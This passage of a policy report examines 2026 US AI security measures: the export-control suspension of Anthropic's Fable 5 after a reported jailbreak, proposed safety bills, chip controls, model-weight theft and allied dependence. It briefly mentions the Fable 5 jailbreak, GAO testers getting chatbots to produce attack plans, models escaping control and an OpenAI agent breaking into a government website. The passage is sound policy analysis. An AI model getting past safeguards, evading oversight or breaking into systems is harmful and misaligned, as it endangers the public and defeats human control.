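The text that the White House published counts the 30-day period back from a model's release to trusted partners, which could happen well before the public gets the model. Lawyers have sometimes described it as a 30-day review before public release, as in an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. An earlier draft called for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico.

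The definition covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but no better at hacking than its rivals. Biden's Order 14110 covered both dangers, as well as models that could evade human control. The narrower definition fits the evidence available in June, which was much stronger on software flaws than on weapons, but it leaves officials with no equivalent process for a model that poses mainly a biological risk.

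Most of the order's firm instructions are for the government itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm newly found software flaws, avoid duplicated searches and decide which patches matter most. The clearinghouse may be the most useful part of the order, because models now find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Trump provided no new money, but asked his budget office to see whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare for AI tools that detect flaws.

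The order also makes it US policy to protect American technology from theft, but it contains no request for developers to improve the security of their model weights. That is a large omission if China is the main concern. In December, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cited a Financial Times report that both companies' security was at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, although Reuters could not verify this.

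Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, whom Hendrix quotes, thought the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding. Even without a licensing law, companies may find it hard to refuse official requests, because officials have shown that they can withdraw a model from sale. Mondaq's analysis cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

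### How Anthropic's models went offline

On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and used Mythos as his main example of the danger. Two days later the Commerce Department restricted two of his company's models. Hendrix and Mondaq's analysis supply most of the known sequence:

1. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. It then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for the general public.
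2. Within days, officials came to believe that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.
3. Officials were unhappy with how Anthropic responded. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness and said it had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
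4. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply.
5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.
6. On 26 June the department let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

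Anthropic disagreed with the order but did not challenge it in court. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that models already on the market carried the same risks, and that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. CyberScoop found that older Claude models and open Chinese models could do the same things, which supports the company's position.

The officials' fear was still understandable. If someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards completely, the public would have the kind of model that Anthropic had withheld in April. Whether such a drastic response was justified therefore depends largely on how much the jailbreak unlocked. A method that worked for only a few requests would not be enough to justify it.

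The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because it applied only to foreigners and a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Officials most likely used export controls because that was the law they had. Export controls give the Commerce Department power over what foreigners receive, while Trump's order of ten days earlier gave nobody the power to withdraw a model. According to Mondaq's analysis, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

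Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the decision "baffling". He contrasted it with the administration's willingness to relax controls on chips for China, and pointed out that allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Taking a model away from defenders does real harm when attackers can use something similar. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the decision a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI", but also thought Anthropic had encouraged this by asking for wide-ranging controls.

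Foreign governments and some businesses took the episode as a warning about relying on American AI. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government because Legion's Canadian staff had lost access. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship information, which would make a narrower cut-off possible in the future.

### Did security concerns cause the June measures?

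The timing is consistent with a real concern about hacking. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April, senior officials discussed it with banks that month, and Trump's staff had a draft order by May. The jailbreak report came only days before the June directive, but officials could act that quickly because they used an existing law. The Five Eyes warning of 22 June came too late to influence either measure.

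Security was also the stated purpose of both measures, although the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also lists American leadership in AI as a goal. The stated purpose is less informative about the directive, because officials who use export controls will naturally talk about security.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. The arrival of Mythos Preview probably prompted both the official warnings and the June order, so the warnings themselves may have had little effect on the order. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Hendrix also cites, thought the administration was trying to keep its light-touch policy while dealing with new cyber risks. That would explain both why Trump acted and why he kept the scheme voluntary.

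The most plausible reading is that a security concern prompted the directive, while mutual distrust between the government and Anthropic helps explain the 90-minute deadline. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to limit a release too, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic cooperated. But the government was already fighting Anthropic in two courts, and a judge later found that the Pentagon, which is separate from the Commerce Department, had punished the company for speaking out. The official who complained of damaged trust was also referring to the government's relationship with Anthropic, not only to a software flaw.

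### The White House accord and "super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Amodei signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company.

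The companies promised strong internal controls, independent outside audits and board supervision. They also agreed to pay attention to cyber and biological risks and to cooperate on safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". In a hostile opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that nobody can enforce the accord.

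That objection is correct, but the promise of outside audits could still matter. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish their own safety limits and keep to them. An auditor could check whether a company had done so, if the company gave it enough access and could not hire a more lenient one instead. The accord also left open the possibility of later regulation.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and other officials have followed him. In their joint statement of 2 December on encryption, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office referred to "super intelligence (SI)" models from American companies, according to the financial technology site The Paypers, but they meant today's frontier models.

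Readers could easily mistake the new term for an official finding that AI has surpassed humans, which it is not. The term could also cause problems in legislation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI too powerful for people to control. If a court used the administration's current definition instead, the ban would cover products already on sale.

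In October Trump also used the term to name a new office, the "Super Intelligence Force", although he has described warnings of human extinction as a hoax. These positions are compatible, because a president can believe that AI will decide which country is strongest, and that criminals will use it for hacking, without believing that people will lose control of it. But a government that dismisses loss of control has little reason to look for it, and the incidents in July showed that a problem can last a long time when nobody is looking for it.

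### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make safety checks compulsory, some of which would give the work to agencies with nuclear expertise. In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a testing programme at the Department of Energy (FedScoop). A House bill from July 2026 would create an evaluation programme at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons (AIP, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that also gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

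*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would instead have licensed outside assessors review whether the largest developers were doing enough about "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and would appear in a public register. Three of the four reportable kinds of incident involve no actual harm. Officials would therefore hear about near misses, but the commentary argues that they could act only on large events.

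The hardest disagreement is about who may block a model. In September, Republican and Democratic senators were working on a safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which appeals to companies that would rather deal with one set of rules.

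Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking a model much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

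Under such a law, the department would have had to persuade a judge before it could stop Fable 5, and a narrow jailbreak would probably not have been enough. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that outcome. Requiring a judge's approval is still a sensible protection against political favouritism, but the delay could be harmful if a model were already helping attackers. A law could reduce that problem by allowing a short emergency suspension that officials must justify in court within a few days.

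On 30 November Amodei went further than the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed risk assessments before training, independent evaluators inside companies, and government authority to block models that fail safety tests. He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. He rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough.

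### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper that circulated in November, takes the comparison with nuclear safety furthest. The paper names no author or sponsor, which makes it hard to judge how much support it has in Congress. It has three main proposals:

- **Hazard levels.** Government scientists and security agencies would sort models by danger and set the safeguards for each level. They would copy the way the Energy Department categorises nuclear hazards and the way health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and officials would publish them within six months.
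- **Resident examiners.** Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and buildings, as their counterparts do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation.
- **Liability for military AI.** AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, or recklessly ignored warning signs, could face lawsuits and penalties.

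Using resident examiners is the most convincing of these ideas, because outsiders have usually arrived after something went wrong. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI and data from one week. An examiner already there might have noticed the earlier unauthorised message boards. Limiting the scope to national security also addresses Commerce Secretary Lutnick's complaint that officials had used security as a pretext for censorship.

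The hazard levels would be harder to get right. The Energy Department can categorise a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it contains. An AI model can become much more capable after training when people give it new tools or better instructions, so examiners would need to reassess it repeatedly. There is also no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The proposal acknowledges part of this problem and would test the levels against real incidents. The system would also do little about open-weight models that people had already copied, or about developers in other countries.

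### What Congress could pass

In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gave supporters of regulation new evidence. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce plans for attacks on American cities or the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. Experts helped check the plans, which the investigators thought could have taken weeks or months to produce without the chatbots.

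This is good evidence that safeguards were failing when the GAO tested the models in the spring. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because the article describes no comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI, and the investigators acknowledged that the details were not new. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January, said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and promised hearings.

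The midterm elections in November improved the chances of legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines worries about dangerous models with anger about power and water use, so it doesn't show support for any particular safety law. Some Republicans are also interested. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can agree on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

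Trump remains the main obstacle to strong AI laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin wants strong AI laws but thinks narrower measures, such as better protection of model weights against Chinese theft, are the most likely to succeed early.

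By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. The June order and the September accord were voluntary, and the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. Officials could still use export law to cut off access to another model at short notice, and developers had no published standard for predicting when that would happen.

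## Why does dependence on foreign chips and models count as a security risk?

American officials applied export law to chips for years before they applied it to Anthropic's models. Governments want to keep rivals from getting what they need to build frontier AI (denial) and to protect their own country's supply (assurance). These concerns are connected because only a handful of companies supply the chips, which lets the United States withhold them from China and would also let it withhold them from an ally.

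### Keeping chips from China

The main controls date from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Washington blocked the chips, then the software and machines China would need to make its own, and then the parts for building those machines. Only a few companies sell this equipment, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, so the plan needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, which Washington negotiated.

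Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept adapting its products to fit the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers most of the history:

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Counted a chip's total processing power and its density, which caught the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, which suits running models better than training them |
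| 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | China reportedly pressed for relief |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, covering the whole world | Trump's officials declined to enforce it |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Beijing restricted imports |

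Biden's officials issued the Diffusion Rule five days before he left office, to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. It exempted 18 close partners from licensing. In most other countries, each company could buy only a limited amount of computing power, although approved data centres could import chips more freely. Officials were expected to refuse licences for exports to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Trump's officials said in 2025 that they would not enforce the rule, but they formally removed it only in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

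Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limited shipments to China and Macau to half of what Nvidia had shipped to American customers. It also required an independent American laboratory to test samples and buyers to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Officials had previously cited national security to justify keeping chips from China, but they now called the change necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that excluding American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors.

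Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Three people told The Information that he had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The obstacle was largely in Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips under Chinese import licences in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

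By November several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On paper, those 600,000 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in about two days. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. At the start of December, American law allowed H200 sales to China under licence, but Nvidia was not shipping any and Beijing was keeping most of the existing stock out of the mainland.

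### Renting what China cannot buy

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers may have sent some of these chips on to China, but renting them to Chinese companies appeared to be legal.

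A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit.

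That is a low limit, since 758 H200s running at full theoretical speed would take more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But it applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. Chips spread out this way would be awkward for training one huge model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

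Renting chips may have mattered much more than direct sales. The bank Jefferies predicted the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter before they stopped. The comparison is rough because some chips in the affected data centres don't serve Chinese customers, and Nvidia expects other buyers to make up the difference.

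### Do the controls slow China down?

The US export controls depend on three assumptions. The first is that building frontier AI requires large numbers of advanced chips, as officials said when they described the purpose of the Diffusion Rule. The second is that China can't make, buy or rent enough of them. The third is that delaying China is worth drawbacks such as lost sales and angry allies, which depends on what the United States does with the extra time.

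The best evidence that limited access to advanced chips still holds China back is how hard its companies have worked to get foreign ones. TechCrunch reported that leading Chinese AI developers gained access abroad to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. They would have had little reason to do this if Chinese chips were as good and plentiful. China's reported pressure over high-bandwidth memory also suggests that its chipmakers are short of it.

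There is also good evidence that chips got through the export controls. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had weakened just enough to sell legally. Chinese companies could also stockpile chips, partly because a 2020 antitrust settlement required Nvidia to let them buy a year's supply. The controls were not tight, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what tight controls would do.

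Comparing models doesn't settle whether the export controls on chips have worked either. AISI estimates that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had been free to buy any chip they wanted.

Critics argue that chip controls push China to build its own industry faster. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s fits this argument, since it seems willing to accept a shortage to protect Chinese chipmakers. But in 2014, long before the controls, China set a goal of leading the world in semiconductors by 2030, so the controls at most made an existing policy more urgent.

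China can also retaliate. In July 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Some former US officials objected to bargaining over security measures, because controls look less necessary for security if Washington will trade them for magnets or a share of Nvidia's revenue.

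### Stealing the finished model

A rival that can't get enough chips to train a model could steal one instead. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, but far fewer than it took to train it. The thief could also remove the developer's safeguards.

A RAND (2024) study on preventing the theft of AI models identified 38 ways to attack a developer, ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. Defenders also have to protect every route, because an attacker with a 20% chance on each of five independent routes would get through at least one about 67% of the time.

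RAND proposed five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The lowest uses ordinary commercial products and stops only amateurs. Level 3 should stop common criminal attacks but not a capable state. The highest level relies on isolating networks to keep out the most capable states, and some of the measures it needs did not yet exist in 2024.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Its two sources were anonymous, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that its security was not good enough against state hackers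 using advanced techniques or against sophisticated insiders, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. These statements make the reported rating credible, but a low rating is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

The companies have improved their defences. By July 2025 OpenAI kept much of its technology on isolated systems, used fingerprint checks for some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless staff had specifically approved them, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of another Financial Times report. Isolating more systems and letting fewer employees see sensitive research would strengthen these defences but slow the company's work. No developer wants to take these steps unless its competitors do too, which is a good argument for a common legal requirement. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies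 "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, another developer could still train a new model on its answers. This technique, called "distillation", requires only access to the product. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using it improperly.

### Who could cut off an ally?

For countries that buy most of their AI from abroad, the question is what they could lose and how fast:

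| Layer | Who controls it | How quickly someone could cut it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Mainly Nvidia for design and TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture, using Dutch, Japanese and American machines | New deliveries could stop at once, but installed chips keep working | Older chips, or Chinese ones |
| Data centres | Local owners or foreign cloud companies | A foreign host could suspend service within hours | Another host quickly, or a new building after months or years |
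| Electricity | Mostly domestic grid operators, some of whom rely on imported fuel | A blackout is immediate, while a fuel embargo takes longer to bite | Backup generators for a short time, or new power stations after years |
| Models | A small number of developers, mainly American and Chinese | A developer can withdraw a closed model at once, but not an open-weight copy that someone has already downloaded | Other closed models, or open-weight ones |
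| Access | The developer or cloud host, under its own government's laws | Anthropic had 90 minutes in June 2026 | Another supplier, or an older model |

American export controls complicate the use of Chinese chips as a substitute for American ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate these controls, because it believed Huawei had broken them in developing the chips.

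Owning chips also doesn't free a country from American law. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre may need permission from Washington to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for new advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one, which may leave Malaysia with more data centres but less control over them.

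### A European bank without Fable 5

A bank in Frankfurt could have adopted Fable 5 when it went on sale on 9 June 2026 and used it to look for flaws in its software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order to cut off foreign users at 5:21pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, which was 11:21pm in Frankfurt. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, until about 12:50am on Saturday, Frankfurt time.

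The bank's software would have started getting error messages instead of answers. Buying the model through an intermediary would not have helped, because Vercel, which passes requests on to many models, also suspended Fable 5 for everyone, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The bank might not have known everything that depended on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* lists internal tools, autonomous agents and systems that forward data automatically among the things such an order can affect.

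Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days, and slightly later for customers of the big cloud companies. To satisfy the US government, Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cyber security questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Some routine programming tasks went there as well. The bank would have needed to retest its systems, even though it had changed nothing.

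Several fallbacks could have helped, at different costs:

| Fallback | Ready that weekend? | Cost in capability | What the bank would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older Claude model | Yes, because Anthropic's other models stayed online | The improvements in the newest model | Anthropic and the US government |
| Another American model, such as GPT-5.5 | Yes, if the bank already had a contract and had tested it | Probably small for simple flaw-finding | Another company under the same government |
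| An open-weight model on the bank's own servers | Only if the bank had installed it earlier | Perhaps four to eight months of progress, and more on the hardest hacking tasks | Imported chips and its own technical staff |
| A domestic frontier model | Not in Britain, where companies had only just announced one | Impossible to know | Probably imported chips |

The best choice for this outage was an older Claude model, which would have kept most services running with little work. Switching to GPT-5.5 would also have protected the bank if Anthropic had lost all its models, but only an open-weight or domestic model would have helped if the US government had cut off every American supplier.

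A hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise letters could probably switch to a model a few months older, but staff would need to have checked the older model's summaries before the emergency. Few hospitals could afford the servers and specialists to run a large open-weight model for a rare outage. Hospitals could share the cost, or go back to writing summaries by hand for 18 days.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it heavily. The same order would have done much more damage a year later, once companies had built it into their daily work.

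### How other governments reacted

European leaders had a chance to object within days, when they met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Meanwhile, the White House and Anthropic were working out between themselves how to judge the severity of flaws in AI models, a question that mattered greatly to the Europeans but that they had no obvious way to influence.

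Many governments were already trying to reduce their dependence. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February. South-East Asia has SEA-LION, India has Sarvam, and the Middle East has Falcon and ALLaM. The European Commission had just proposed a package on technological sovereignty, and a group that included BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" in Britain. These projects began before the order, so the cut-off can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a much better example of the risk.

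Some countries may turn to China. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. An American order meant to protect national security could therefore help a Chinese competitor, though one 18-day outage probably didn't change many contracts by itself.

Britain then discovered that its testing institute, AISI, was vulnerable too. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Later in 2026 the White House barred testing bodies outside the United States from some new American models. AISI was still working with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late July, so the ban probably came after that or covered only newer models. AISI had regained access by 12 October, after lobbying by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely,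 if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

The episode is more worrying than a bank's outage because it affected a government's ability to find out what the models can do. If Britain can't test a model, it has to rely on what the developer or the US government chooses to tell it. Britain's access had depended on goodwill. The EU's AI Act gives officials a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, but that right might be hard to use against an American company if the US government had forbidden it to cooperate.

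### Can a middle power buy independence?

The case for a sovereign model is that a government needs one that nobody abroad can withdraw and that is good enough to keep essential services running, even if it isn't the best in the world. Local developers can also train it on languages that foreign companies handle badly and on sensitive records those companies should not see. The work trains specialists who can judge foreign models and repair domestic ones. A country with a tolerable alternative would have less to fear from an American threat to cut off access.

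Opponents of national models argue that countries would each pay for much the same work, and that each model would start to go out of date as soon as the leading companies released a better one. Most of these models would also run on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. A British model on imported chips would protect Britain from an order like the one in June, but it wouldn't protect Britain for long if another order stopped deliveries of new chips and spare parts.

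China's experience is the strongest evidence that full independence is hard to achieve. China has far more money and engineers than any middle power and has been trying to build a complete chip industry since 2014, but its leading AI developers were still looking for American chips in other countries in 2026. A country the size of Britain or France is very unlikely to do better alone.

A middle power can usefully pay for a wider choice of foreign suppliers, even though it will still depend on them. Keeping a second supplier ready is cheap and would have been enough in June. Storing an open-weight model, along with the chips and staff to run it, costs more but protects against losing every American service at once. Adapting an existing open-weight model gives nearly the same protection as training one from scratch, for much less money, but the foreign developer may decide not to publish the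 next version.

A single country would find it much harder to justify training a frontier model from scratch on security grounds alone. The strongest reason would be military or intelligence work, where a government may distrust a foreign developer's training data or be unwilling to rely on a model that has fallen behind. Several allies could share the cost, but each would then need the others to agree on who may use the model and for what.

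Some middle powers can also make others depend on them. Washington had to negotiate with the Dutch government to make its chip controls work because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is based in the Netherlands. Britain hopes to use its experience in chip design to develop ways of verifying what AI systems do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Being useful to the United States doesn't guarantee access, as AISI's experience showed, but it gives a government something to bargain with when it loses access.

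## How are Britain, Australia and the European Union preparing?

Britain, Australia and the European Union rely mostly on American companies for frontier AI, so they have less influence over developers than the US government does. In 2026 Britain put money into its defences, and Australia promised a new law after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. The EU already had a law, and in August it gained the power to enforce its rules on frontier developers.

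### Britain's warnings and its cyber bill

Some of Britain's preparations predate the alarms of 2026. In September 2024 ministers added data centres to the country's critical national infrastructure, which gave operators priority help in a crisis and a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats. The ministers were mainly worried about outages and cyber attacks that could disrupt hospitals or banks. The new status did not itself impose security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would do so by putting data centres and large IT service companies under rules that already apply to essential services such as water and electricity.

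By July 2026 ministers were using much stronger language. Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, wrote for the think tank Chatham House that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". She argued that countries had reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and "cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent", according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

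Cooper's comparison is a fair argument for acting early, but a poor guide to what an agreement would look like. Governments built the atomic bomb and could agree to limit it, while private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. Hiroshima also showed what the bomb could do, but experts still disagree about the worst that AI could do. The Next Web suggested that Cooper had a domestic motive too, because Labour politicians were positioning themselves for a likely Andy Burnham government and reports named someone else as the favourite for Cooper's job.

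As prime minister, Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) began with the child workers of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but these achieved little until the government appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts. The comparison also exposes a weakness in his position, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, while AISI can examine a model only if its developer agrees and, as Britain learned in 2026, the US government doesn't object.

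The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the measures that went with the speech. The government would:

- extend two pilots in which officials used AI to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems;
- explore changes to the cyber bill and related rules to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including AI that evades human oversight;
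- look at how organisations could identify and report near misses;
- work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

Only the first of these was well under way. Four days before the speech, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

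The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, objected that Narayan had announced no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers. It also warned that any reporting rules might apply only to the operators of essential services, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. That would be a serious gap, because a hospital may be able to report a break-in without knowing that an AI agent did it, while the developer has the agent's records.

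The government's statements of 12 October only partly answer this. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not commit to a law on developers. He only asked them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests the institute read the plan correctly.

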